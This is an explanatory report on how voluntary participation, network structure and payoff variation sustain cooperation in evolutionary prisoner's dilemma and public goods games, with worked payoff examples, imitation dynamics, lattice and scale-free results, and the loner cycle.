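# How voluntary participation, changing networks and changing payoffs sustain cooperation in the networked prisoner's dilemma

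## The prisoner's dilemma in a population

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players. Each earns more by refusing to help the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both help than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made it famous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry. The police hold two burglars in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year on a minor charge. If both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the silent accomplice serves three. Staying silent is cooperating with the other burglar, and confessing is defecting. Confessing takes a year off a burglar's own sentence whatever the accomplice does, so both confess and each serves two years instead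 of one.

Evolutionary game theory applies the game to a population. Each player has a strategy and collects payoffs from the others it meets. A strategy spreads when the players who use it earn more, either because others copy them or because they leave more offspring. Since players do not need to reason about the best move, the same mathematics applies to organisms that cannot reason. Szabó and Fáth, in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, mention fish that take turns releasing eggs and sperm, and viruses that share an infected cell. The puzzle is how helpers survive in such a population when those who never help earn more.

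### The payoffs and two shorthand versions

Four numbers describe the game. Both players get the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. A lone defector gets the temptation T, and the cooperator it exploits gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

T > R > P > S.

T > R means that a player does better by defecting against a cooperator, and P > S means that the same is true against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. But because R > P, both players would do better if both cooperated. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

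In the classic two-person game, only the order of these four payoffs matters. In a population their sizes matter too, because players add up their payoffs from several partners and compare totals. Varying all four payoffs independently is awkward, so most of the literature uses one of two versions with fewer parameters.

| What happens | General payoff | One-parameter form | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
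| Both cooperate | R | 1 | b − c |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | T | T | b |
| Both defect | P | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | S | 0 | −c |

The one-parameter form goes back to Martin Nowak and Robert May, whose 1992 model put the game on a grid. Only the temptation T varies, usually between 1 and 2, the upper limit following from 2R > T + S. (Many papers write b for this temptation. Here b always means the benefit in the donation game.)

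In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does neither. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so T > R > P > S. Defecting saves a player exactly c against either kind of partner, since T − R and P − S both equal c. Tucker's burglars are playing a donation game, because staying silent adds one year to a burglar's own sentence and takes two years off the accomplice's.

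The one-parameter form is a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs P and S are both zero, so the condition P > S fails, and a cooperator who faces a defector would gain nothing by defecting as well. Physicists therefore call it the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, as Perc and Grigolini (2013) explain in *Collective behavior and evolutionary games*. If S is greater than P, the game becomes the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and cooperators and defectors can coexist without any special mechanism.

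Nowak and May found that a slightly negative S left the qualitative behaviour of their grid model unchanged, but this result covers only small losses. When the simulations in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) switched from the weak form to the donation game, cooperation fell sharply because defectors could now inflict a loss on cooperators. For example, if b = 3 and c = 1, dividing all payoffs by 2 makes mutual cooperation earn 1, as in the weak form. The temptation is then 1.5 and the sucker's payoff is −0.5. The weak form with T = 1.5 has the same temptation but leaves out the loss of 0.5. A level of cooperation measured in one form therefore does not carry over to the other, even at equal temptation.

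### Evolution by imitation

Every player in the basic model is either a cooperator, who always cooperates, or a defector, who always defects. Players have no memory, so they cannot sustain cooperation by retaliating. This rules out tit-for-tat, the best-known remedy for the dilemma, in which a player cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move.

A simulation begins by giving each player a strategy at random and then repeats one small step. The computer picks a player at random, then picks one of that player's neighbours, and adds up what each of the two earns from all its own partners. The player then copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

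1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K]).

K is the noise level. When K is close to zero, the player copies a neighbour who earns more and never one who earns less. When K is very large, the player copies the neighbour about half the time, whatever the payoffs. In between, players usually copy neighbours who earn more but sometimes copy one who earns less, because they misjudge payoffs or make mistakes. A Monte Carlo step is a round in which each player has, on average, one chance to update.

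In an example using the one-parameter form, each player has four partners and K = 0.4. A cooperator with three cooperating partners and one defecting partner earns 3. The defecting partner has two cooperators among its four partners, so with T = 1.2 it earns 2.4. If the simulation picks the defector to update and the cooperator as its model, the exponent is (2.4 − 3)/0.4 = −1.5, and the defector turns cooperator with probability 1/(1 + 0.223), about 0.82. If the roles are reversed, the cooperator turns defector with probability 0.18. With less noise, at K = 0.1, these probabilities become 0.998 and 0.002. With more noise, at K = 10, they are almost equal, at 0.515 and 0.485. If K stays at 0.4 but the temptation rises to T = 1.6, the defector earns 3.2 and its chance of copying the cooperator drops to 0.38.

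The cooperator can earn more than the defector in this example only because the two players get their payoffs from different partners. When they play each other, the defector always gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets 0.

Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, adopted this rule partly because each player only has to look at one neighbour instead of finding the best earner around them. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, prefer it to the obvious alternative, copying with a probability proportional to the neighbour's advantage, for a technical reason. Under that alternative, nobody ever imitates a worse performer, and the copying probability has a kink where the payoffs are equal, which changes the fluctuations near the point where cooperators die out. Other studies, such as the recent *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, use unconditional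 imitation, in which each player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than it does. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) runs the same games under five different rules.

Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the noisy rule as halving K, so a value of K is meaningful only relative to the payoffs.

### Why cooperators vanish when everyone mixes

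In a well-mixed population anyone may meet anyone. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns x per game on average in the one-parameter form. A defector meets cooperators equally often and takes T from each, so it earns xT. The defector's lead is

xT − x = x(T − 1),

which is positive whenever T > 1 and any cooperators remain. In the donation game a cooperator earns xb − c and a defector xb, a lead of c at every value of x.

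Imitation turns this lead into a decline. The share x changes only when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, which happens in proportion to x(1 − x). Subtracting the probability of one switch from the probability of the other, and writing k for the number of games each player plays, gives the one-parameter form's rate of change per Monte Carlo step:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh[k x(T − 1) / 2K].

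Every factor after the minus sign is positive while both strategies are present, so x falls towards zero from any mixed starting point. With half the population cooperating, T = 1.5, k = 4 and K = 0.4, the share of cooperators initially falls by about 21 percentage points per step. More games or less noise changes how fast x falls, but it still approaches zero. Cooperation also dies out under the older replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average.

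In the one-parameter form, defectors earn only from cooperators, so their payoff lead shrinks as cooperators become rarer and the decline in cooperation slows. With the numbers above, about 0.4 per cent of players still cooperate after a hundred steps. In the donation game with the same temptation (b = 3 and c = 1, rescaled as before), the lead never shrinks, and once cooperators are rare, each step removes about 63 per cent of those left. When no cooperators remain, everyone earns zero, even though each player who switched was on average copying someone richer.

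This result holds for imitation, which can only spread strategies that somebody already plays. Szabó and Fáth show that some cooperation persists even in a well-mixed population if each player instead works out which strategy would earn more against its current partners, and errs with a probability set by K. With the numbers used above, the share of cooperators settles at about 24 per cent. As the noise grows, this share rises from zero towards one half, the level that pure guessing would produce, but it can never exceed that level because players cooperate only by mistake.

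### Networks and the yardstick

On a network, players meet fixed partners instead of random ones. Each player is a node, each partnership is a link, and a player's degree k is the number of its partners. Unless stated otherwise, players in the models discussed here both play with their neighbours and copy from them. The well-mixed calculation's assumption that cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often need not hold on a network, so a cooperator whose neighbours are mostly cooperators can earn more than a defector whose neighbours are mostly defectors. Szabó and Fáth point out that a large population still behaves as if well mixed when each player has only a few partners but draws new ones at random every round.

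Four kinds of network recur in this research. A **lattice** is a regular grid. On the square lattice, each player usually has four neighbours, or eight if diagonal ones count, and the grid's edges wrap around so that no player is on a border. The neighbourhoods of nearby players overlap heavily, and small loops of links occur throughout the grid.

A **random regular graph** also gives every player the same degree but places the links at random. In a large random regular graph, short loops are so rare that the network around any player looks like a branching tree. Comparing it with a lattice of the same degree separates the effect of local loops from the effect of the number of partners.

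A **small-world network** lies between a lattice and a random graph. It starts as a lattice or a ring, and a small fraction of its links are then redirected to distant players. Redirecting about one link in a hundred is enough to make typical distances short while keeping most of the local structure. Among a million players with four links each, two players are typically on the order of a thousand steps apart on a square lattice and about ten on a random graph. Hauert and Szabó use a version in which every player has the same number of links, and redirecting all of its links yields a random regular graph.

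In a **scale-free network**, degrees are very unequal. The share of players with degree k falls as k^−γ, with γ typically between 2 and 3, so a few hubs have very many partners. The standard method for building one, from Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, adds players one at a time and links each preferentially to players who already have many links. It gives γ = 3, so players with twice the degree are one-eighth as common. Because hubs play more games than others, a model has to specify whether players compare total or average payoffs. On the three other kinds of network, when all degrees are equal, this choice is equivalent to changing K.

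This report measures cooperation by the cooperation level, the share of cooperators once a model has settled down. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies, and imitation cannot bring it back. The time this takes grows very rapidly with population size, so simulators use large populations and average over long periods. Hauert and Szabó ran between 160,000 and a million players and averaged over 10,000 to a million Monte Carlo steps. Another useful measure is the temptation T, or the cost, at which the cooperation level reaches zero. In a well-mixed population, cooperators cannot survive any T above 1. Many fixed networks raise that limit, though often only a little.

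The well-mixed calculation also assumed that everybody plays, that nobody chooses partners and that the payoffs stay the same. Each of the three mechanisms drops one of these assumptions. Under voluntary participation, a player can decline the game and become a loner, who receives a small fixed payoff. On a changing network, players can cut links to partners who exploit them and form links to others. With changing payoffs, the rewards vary over time, either independently of what the players do or in response to it. In *Environment-dependent payoffs in finite populations* (2013), for example, they depend on the number of cooperators.

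## What a fixed network does for cooperation

On a fixed network, cooperators survive by forming clusters, in which only those on the edge play against defectors. Players copy only their neighbours, so whether a cluster grows or shrinks depends on the payoffs of the players on either side of its edge.

### Payoffs at the edge of a cluster

Suppose a straight border separates cooperators from defectors on a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, with the one-parameter payoffs. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours, two beside it and one behind, so it earns 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns T. Since T is below 2, the cooperator earns more, and defectors along the border tend to become cooperators.

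A lone defector among cooperators, by contrast, earns 4T while each of its four neighbours earns 3, so for any T above 1 the neighbours tend to become defectors. Its payoff falls as they switch. Once one neighbour has switched, each defector has three cooperating partners and earns 3T. Once all four have switched, the original defector earns nothing.

A cooperator next to a defector earns at most 3, while a defector earns T from each neighboring cooperator. If T is below 1.5, a defector with one or two cooperating neighbors earns less than a border cooperator with three, but a defector with three or four always earns more. Cooperators therefore spread along the straight edges of a cluster, while defectors spread where the edge is ragged and single defectors reach into the cluster.

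A fixed network needs enough links to sustain cooperation. On a ring where each player has two partners, a cooperator at the border earns 1 and the defector beside it earns at least T, so cooperators always lose when players imitate their neighbours.

### Nowak and May's grid

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, all players updated simultaneously and without noise, each copying the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Most runs used eight neighbours, and in some of them each player also played against itself, which gave every cooperator one extra point. Runs that began with a single defector among cooperators produced shifting symmetrical patterns, and random starts often led to lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors.

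With eight neighbours and no self-play, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3T, so cooperators advance when T is below 5/3 (about 1.67). The whole row of facing defectors switches at once, so the border stays straight and can advance again in the next round. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the border does not move. The facing defectors earn more than the border cooperators, but each border cooperator copies a neighbour one row back that earns 8, and so keeps cooperating.

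Szabó and Fáth describe a narrow range of temptation values, from T = 8/5 to 5/3, in which defectors advance along irregular boundaries and cooperators advance along straight ones. These opposing advances balance at a cooperation level that hardly depends on the starting mixture. At lower temptations the lattice usually freezes or cycles among a few states, and the final cooperation level depends on the starting mixture.

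In simulations of this model, cooperation collapses suddenly near T = 5/3. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, found that the edge arithmetic explains only the last step of this collapse. He ran the model without self-play on 10,000 players, with 1,000 runs of 100 rounds at each temptation. The cooperation level was 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at T = 1.65 and 0.0002 at T = 1.67. Square blocks of cooperators could still grow throughout the first part of this fall. That part came from the irregular clusters, which did most of the spreading at lower temptations but stopped growing or broke up from about T = 1.60. The final drop came when the rectangular blocks stopped growing as well.

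Above T = 5/3, the only clusters of cooperators left were complete rectangles at least three players long and three wide. Such a block can persist until T reaches 8/3, but a random start rarely produces one, partly because stray cooperators nearby raise the earnings of the defectors around it. The tiny cooperation level in this range therefore reflects how often a block forms by chance. The levels for T between 1.60 and 1.66 are less certain because each lattice still had about 60 changing clusters when the runs stopped.

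Segovia-Martin repeated the runs on a random regular graph, also with eight neighbours per player. Cooperation declined much earlier as T rose, from 0.92 at T = 1.10 to 0.19 at T = 1.45, and stayed near 0.001 from T = 1.55 to 1.95. Compact blocks cannot form because this network has almost no short loops. The cooperators that survived were usually in stars, where one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, so each neighbour copies it instead of a defector.

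With four neighbours, the lattice passes through more stages as T rises. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein compared payoffs for every arrangement that can occur at a border between cooperators and defectors. In the one-parameter form, their conditions give a majority of cooperators when T is below 4/3. A defector touching three cooperators then earns 3T, less than the 4 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so the cooperators it touches have a higher-earning cooperator to copy. Above 4/3, the defector earns more, and such defectors break into clusters of cooperators. Up to T = 3/2, border cooperators earning 3 still beat defectors earning 2T, so clusters keep growing and splitting, and cooperators are a fluctuating minority. Between 3/2 and 2, cooperators survive only in small clusters.

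Nowak and May called the middle range spatial chaos. In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, Aydogmus (2026) ran pairs of lattices that differed in a few players' strategies and tracked how many players differed later. Whether the difference grew at first depended strongly on the initial share of cooperators, and in large parts of the payoff range it grew and then died out. But lasting chaos had the same limits whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent of players began as cooperators. When S = 0, these limits are again T = 4/3 and T = 3/2.

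Aydogmus also found conditions under which a very small disturbance fades but a larger one keeps the lattice chaotic indefinitely. With 20 per cent initial cooperators, this happens across the whole range from 4/3 to 3/2. A lattice that recovers from one player's change of strategy may therefore still be unstable. These results hold for noise-free, simultaneous imitation of the best neighbour, and noise would probably blur the sharp limits.

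### Thresholds under noisy imitation

Under the noisy rule, one randomly chosen player at a time compares itself with one neighbour, so a straight border no longer advances as a row. On the four-neighbour lattice, the first defector to switch to cooperation has only one cooperating neighbour, the one behind it, and earns 1. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours each and earn 2T, so the ragged border favours defectors.

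Szabó and Tőke studied cooperation among players who each have eight neighbours and also play against themselves. In the noise-free model, cooperators here advance along straight borders up to T = 2. With random updating, cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels tested (K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5).

Szabó and Fáth report that with four neighbours, no self-play and K = 0.4, cooperators die out above T = 1.073. Self-play, in which each player also plays against itself, raises this threshold a great deal because only cooperators earn a point from it. In Szabó and Tőke's version with four neighbours and self-play, cooperators survive up to T = 1.66 at K = 0.5. Thresholds from different papers are comparable only if both include self-play or both leave it out.

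Just below the threshold, cooperators live in scattered colonies that move, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Infections behave the same way in models of an epidemic that is close to dying out. In both cases, the surviving share is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58. Halving that distance therefore removes about a third of the remaining cooperators, and the share falls faster as the threshold gets closer.

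### Why some noise helps

On the square lattice, a moderate amount of noise, meaning mistakes by the players, helps cooperators. At T = 1.03, cooperators survive only if the noise level K lies between 0.084 and 1.151. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, locates the extinction threshold, the value of T above which cooperators die out, at many noise levels. The threshold is highest near K = 0.32, at roughly T = 1.1, and falls to 1 as the noise goes to either zero or infinity. Even at the best noise level, cooperators on this lattice survive only if exploiting a cooperator earns at most about 10 per cent more than cooperating with one.

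The payoffs may explain why noise matters. In a two-by-two block of cooperators among defectors, with T = 1.03, each cooperator earns 2 and each defector touching the block earns 1.03, so the block tends to grow. But if one defector above the block switches to cooperation, the defector beside the newcomer touches two cooperators, the newcomer and a corner of the block, and earns 2.06. The corner cooperator earns 2. Without noise, this lead of only 0.06 decides every comparison between the two, so the corner cooperator can copy the defector but the defector can't copy the cooperator.

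At K = 0.32, this small lead has little effect. The defector copies the corner cooperator with probability 0.45, and the corner copies the defector with probability 0.55. The larger lead that made the block grow, 2 against 1.03, still leads to copying with probability 0.95. At K = 10 that probability drops to 0.52, so the cooperators lose this advantage too. Moderate noise thus removes most of the effect of small payoff differences, which tend to favour defectors when T is just above 1, but keeps most of the effect of the larger ones that favour clusters.

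### Overlapping triangles

Some networks do not need noise to sustain cooperation. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki compared the square lattice with two other networks that also give every player four neighbours. In one, players form groups of four who are all partners of one another, and each player has a single link to another group. Its thresholds were almost identical to those of the square lattice. The other was the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet only at their corners. Its threshold is highest at zero noise, where it reaches T = 3/2, and declines steadily as the noise grows.

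The reason is how clusters of cooperators grow. In a triangle of cooperators surrounded by defectors on the kagome lattice, each cooperator earns 2. Each defector next to one of them earns T, so a neighbouring defector is likely to switch to cooperation. The new cooperator has one cooperating partner and earns 1, so it could easily switch back. But it shares a triangle with the cooperator it copied and one remaining defector. That defector now earns 2T, while the original cooperator has three cooperating partners and earns 3. If T is below 3/2, the defector is likely to copy the original cooperator, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. The process can then repeat at the next corner.

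On the square lattice, a player and the neighbour it copies have no partner in common, so there are no triangles. In the lattice of four-player groups, triangles overlap within a group but do not connect one group to the next. Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators can survive at vanishing noise only where overlapping triangles form a connected structure through the whole network. The conjecture fits the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours, which keep their cooperators, and the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles and lose them. A ring on which each player is linked to its first and second neighbours is an exception, because it has overlapping triangles but its threshold still appears to fall to 1 as the noise vanishes.

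Triangles lose their importance at high noise, where the random regular graph gives the most cooperation among networks with four neighbours per player. But no structure raises the threshold above 1 when copying is nearly random. Santos and Pacheco found that cooperators on a ring can survive when each player has between 4 and about 64 neighbours, but the range of T over which they survive shrinks as the number of neighbours rises, because a player with many neighbours meets something close to a well-mixed population.

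On small-world networks where every node has the same number of links, replacing more local links with long-distance ones lowers cooperation when the temptation to defect is small and raises it when the temptation is large.

### Hubs

All the networks so far give each player the same number of partners. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco let this number vary by placing the game on scale-free networks with an average degree of 4. Each player compared total payoffs with a randomly chosen neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators were the majority for all T from 1 to 2, a range in which lattices support few or none under noisy imitation.

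Szabó and Fáth explain the effect with two linked hubs, one a cooperator and one a defector. Each hub also has 49 partners with few links of their own, and half of these partners cooperate at first. At T = 1.5 the defecting hub earns about 38 and the cooperating hub about 25. Both earn far more than their partners with few links, so those partners copy the hub they are linked to.

Imitation turns the cooperating hub's partners into cooperators, which raises its income towards 49. It also turns the defecting hub's partners into defectors, which lowers that hub's income towards the 1.5 it collects from the other hub. Eventually the cooperating hub is the richest player in the neighbourhood, and the defecting hub is likely to copy it. In simulations of this small network, cooperation spread in this way provided that the hubs had many partners and outside players did not disturb those partners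 too often.

High cooperation on scale-free networks depends on links between hubs, because without them a defecting hub has no successful cooperator to copy. If these links are removed, high cooperation disappears, so a skewed degree distribution is not enough to sustain it. Consistent with this, *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2009) found that cooperation fared poorly on a type of scale-free network that lacks the usual links among its oldest nodes and has long distances between players.

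The gain also depends on players comparing total payoffs. In *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, Wu, Xu and Wang reproduced Santos and Pacheco's high cooperation with total payoffs. When they instead divided each player's payoff by its number of partners and used the same kind of copying rule, cooperators almost disappeared above T = 1.4. When they also allowed players to copy someone who earned less, cooperators died out completely above a certain temptation. The random regular graph gave broadly similar results under each rule, so the scale-free network had little advantage.

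In the two-hub example, the cooperating hub earns a total of 25 from 50 games, an average of about 0.5, while a small cooperator whose two partners both cooperate averages 1. When payoffs are averaged, small players no longer have a strong reason to copy a hub, so a cooperating hub cannot quickly surround itself with cooperators.

Comparing total payoffs makes sense if each extra partner adds to a player's payoff without using extra time or resources, as might happen when success means more offspring or wealth. Comparing averages is better if each partnership takes up time or resources that could have gone elsewhere.

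Other changes to the model can reverse the ranking of networks. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014) described a variant in which random graphs and small-world networks support more cooperation than scale-free ones. They also cited an experiment in which unequal degrees did not raise cooperation among people.

### The rule b/c > k

For the donation game there is a simple formula. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, showed that a network on which everyone has k partners favours cooperation if

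b/c > k.

For selection to favour cooperators, the benefit of an act of help (b) divided by its cost (c) must exceed the number of partners each player has (k). If b = 3 and c = 1, this condition holds on a ring, where k = 2, but not on a square lattice, where k = 4.

The formula assumes death–birth updating and weak selection. Under death–birth updating, a randomly chosen player dies in each step and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place, with each neighbour's chance of being copied proportional to its fitness. Under weak selection, the game affects fitness only slightly. A player's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero.

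Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the empty place. The dead player helped both or neither, so any difference in the benefits they receive comes from their other k − 1 partners. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among these than the defector has, because copies end up next to their originals, and so it receives an extra benefit b. But it also loses c for each of its k partners, while the defector loses nothing. The cooperator therefore has the higher expected payoff if b > kc, which is the rule.

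Small changes to the update rule can decide whether cooperation succeeds. On a ring, as shown above, cooperators lose under imitation because the defector at the border receives help from the cooperator it compares itself with. Under death–birth updating, the two competitors are on opposite sides of the empty site and do not play each other, so the defector gets no direct help from its rival. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* reports that cooperation needs b/c > k + 2 if a player under death–birth updating may also keep its own strategy, with a chance that depends on its own fitness. Under birth–death updating, in which the population selects a parent by fitness and the offspring replaces a random neighbour, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed.

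Selection "favours" cooperation here if it raises at all the probability that cooperators eventually take over, compared with a game that has no effect on fitness. In such a game, n cooperators among N players take over with probability n/N. In a population of 1,000, a lone cooperator with b/c just above k therefore has a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* extends the calculation to any starting arrangement, using the average mix of strategies among players' neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. The extinction thresholds for T instead concern whether a large mixed population keeps some cooperators for a very long time, and neither kind of threshold can be converted into the other.

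The original derivation used an approximation that ignores loops in the network, though simulations agreed with it reasonably well. Later work made the result more exact and more general. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows links of different strengths, as long as each player's links have the same total strength, and replaces k with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours a player effectively has.

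Hubs help cooperation less under the formula than in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, in which payoffs strongly affected who copied whom. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) found that a cooperator that starts on a well-connected node has a better chance of taking over. But *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* found that on large networks with unequal degrees, the critical b/c is still about equal to the average degree if all players update equally often. It is lower if players with many partners update less often than those with few, and higher if they update more often.

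## Voluntary participation without a network

On a fixed network, cooperators survive by clustering. Clusters cannot form in a well-mixed population, but cooperators can still survive there if players may choose not to play, even when players have no memory and cannot recognise or punish defectors. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) showed this for the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups, in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*.

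### The game and its cycle

From time to time, n players drawn at random from a large population get the chance to play. Each cooperator pays 1 into a common pool and each defector pays nothing. The pool then grows by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and all participants, including the defectors, share it equally. Because r is greater than 1, cooperators in a group of their own earn r − 1 each, while a group of defectors earns 0. But r is less than n, so a cooperator in a full group gets back only r/n of its own contribution and would earn more by defecting.

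A loner declines to play and takes a fixed income σ, where 0 < σ < r − 1. Abstaining is therefore better than playing among defectors and worse than playing among cooperators. If only one of the n players wants to take part, no game takes place and that player also gets σ. Players commit to a strategy before the group forms, so cooperators cannot choose to play with one another.

With n = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, five cooperators earn 2 each, but if one of them switches to defecting, it earns 2.4 and the others earn 1.4. Defectors therefore spread among cooperators. Once most participants are defectors, they earn close to nothing while a loner still earns 1, so loners spread. Once nearly everyone abstains, the few games that go ahead mostly have two participants. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 grows to 3 and returns 1.5 to the player who made it, so a player earns more by contributing.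 Two cooperators earn 2 each, twice what a loner earns, so cooperators spread. As more players join, groups grow and a player again earns more by defecting. This is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Cooperators can return even though a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, because cooperators can still earn more on average across groups. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Hauert and colleagues give an example with r = 5 and two groups of ten. In the first group, eight cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4. In the second, two cooperators earn 0 and eight defectors earn 1. Defectors do better in both groups, yet cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most cooperators are in the first group, where everyone earns more.

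This happens even if no one sorts the players, because every cooperator contributes to its own group's pool, and in a small group one contribution makes a large difference.

### When defecting stops paying

When S players take part, a cooperator who switches to defecting saves its contribution of 1 but loses the share r/S that would have come back to it. Its net gain is 1 − r/S, which is positive only if S is larger than r.

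How many players take part depends on the share z of loners in the population. With n = 5 and r = 3, a player who has decided to play faces these chances:

| Participants | Gain from defecting | Chance if 20% abstain | Chance if 46% abstain | Chance if 70% abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
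| 1 (no game) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| **Average gain** | | **0.25** | **0.00** | **−0.18** |

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, derived a general formula for this average, the defectors' payoff minus the cooperators':

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(n−1) − (r/n)(1 − z^n)/(1 − z).

The leading 1 is the contribution that a defector saves. The last term is the average return on that contribution, calculated as if the pool were multiplied even for a player with no partners. A player has no partners with probability z^(n−1) and then does not play, so the middle term corrects for this case.

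When nobody abstains, F equals 1 − r/n, or 0.4 in the example. It falls as loners become more common and reaches zero near z = 0.46, above which cooperators earn more than defectors. The loner income σ does not appear in the formula, so it affects how many people abstain but not this threshold.

F changes sign exactly once if r is greater than 2 and never if r is 2 or less. This is because when almost everyone abstains, nearly all the games that go ahead are between two players, and a contribution then returns r/2 to the contributor. If this is less than 1, defecting gives the higher payoff however many players abstain. In larger groups, more of the players must abstain before cooperating gives the higher payoff. With r = 3, raising n from 5 to 10 moves the sign change to about z = 0.76.

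### Why nobody gets richer

Let f be the share of cooperators among the players who are willing to take part. A game earns its participants (r − 1)f each on average, so playing beats abstaining when (r − 1)f is greater than σ. Under the replicator equation, the two shares change as follows:

df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(n−1))[σ − (r − 1)f]

In the example, loners become more common whenever fewer than half of the willing players cooperate. Cooperators gain on defectors whenever more than 46 per cent of the population abstains. The population therefore circles around a mixture of about 27 per cent cooperators, 27 per cent defectors and 46 per cent loners. Hauert and colleagues proved that every such path is a closed loop, so the population keeps returning to its starting mixture.

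The average payoff over a cycle follows from the loners alone. If P is the average payoff in the whole population at a given moment, the replicator equation for loners is dz/dt = z(σ − P). Dividing both sides by z gives

d(ln z)/dt = σ − P.

After a full cycle, z is back at its starting value, and so is ln z. The average of σ − P over the cycle is therefore zero, so P averages σ. The shares of cooperators and defectors also return to their starting values, so by the same reasoning each group's payoff, averaged over the cycle, equals the population's average, σ.

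Volunteering thus keeps cooperators in the population, but players earn no more on average than loners. In the example both earn 1, which is better than the 0 that everyone earns when participation is compulsory and defectors take over, but half of what universal cooperation would bring. Hauert and colleagues compare the players to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, in whose country one has to run to stay in the same place.

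A more productive public good (a higher r) lowers the proportion of cooperators among the willing players, which averages σ/(r − 1) on every cycle. At the central mixture, raising r from 3 to 4 in the example increases the share of willing players from 54 to 80 per cent, but nearly all the additional willing players are defectors. Cooperators stay at about 27 per cent of the population, and the average payoff stays at 1.

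Whether the cycles close exactly depends on the learning rule, which is why Hauert and colleagues call their model highly degenerate. In their 2002 simulations of 5,000 players, each player always copied a randomly chosen player if that player earned more, and the shares of the three strategies settled into stable oscillations. If players instead switch to whichever strategy is currently best, the oscillations die down and the three strategies coexist in fixed proportions. Each strategy then earns σ, since otherwise players would still be switching. Cooperators therefore survive, and players make no long-run gain, even without closed cycles.

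### Why the cycle fails for pairs

With n = 2 the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma. It is the donation game with benefit r/2 and cost 1 − r/2, and r has to be less than 2 for the cost to be positive. The formula for the defectors' advantage becomes

F(z) = (1 − r/2)(1 − z).

This is positive for every z below 1, because abstention can cancel a game between two players but cannot turn it into a smaller game in which contributing gives the higher payoff. Defectors therefore always gain on cooperators, and f falls steadily. Once (r − 1)f is below σ, loners gain on everyone else, and since f never recovers, the whole population ends up abstaining. A single burst of cooperation can occur before this happens if cooperators are common enough among the initial participants.

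Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, found the same outcome with the one-parameter payoffs and noisy imitation. From any starting mixture, a well-mixed population playing in pairs ended up consisting entirely of loners, who earn σ. Loners prevent universal defection, but they sustain cooperators in pairwise games only if the population is also structured, for example as a lattice.

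### Optional play before the loner model

The pairwise result seems to conflict with earlier experiments in which people did better when they could refuse to play a prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and colleagues remark that most work on the dilemma had assumed players cannot leave, an incidental feature of the original story about two prisoners. They credit this observation to Robyn Dawes and John Orbell and also cite John Batali and Philip Kitcher, who in 1995 compared the evolution of altruism in optional and compulsory games.

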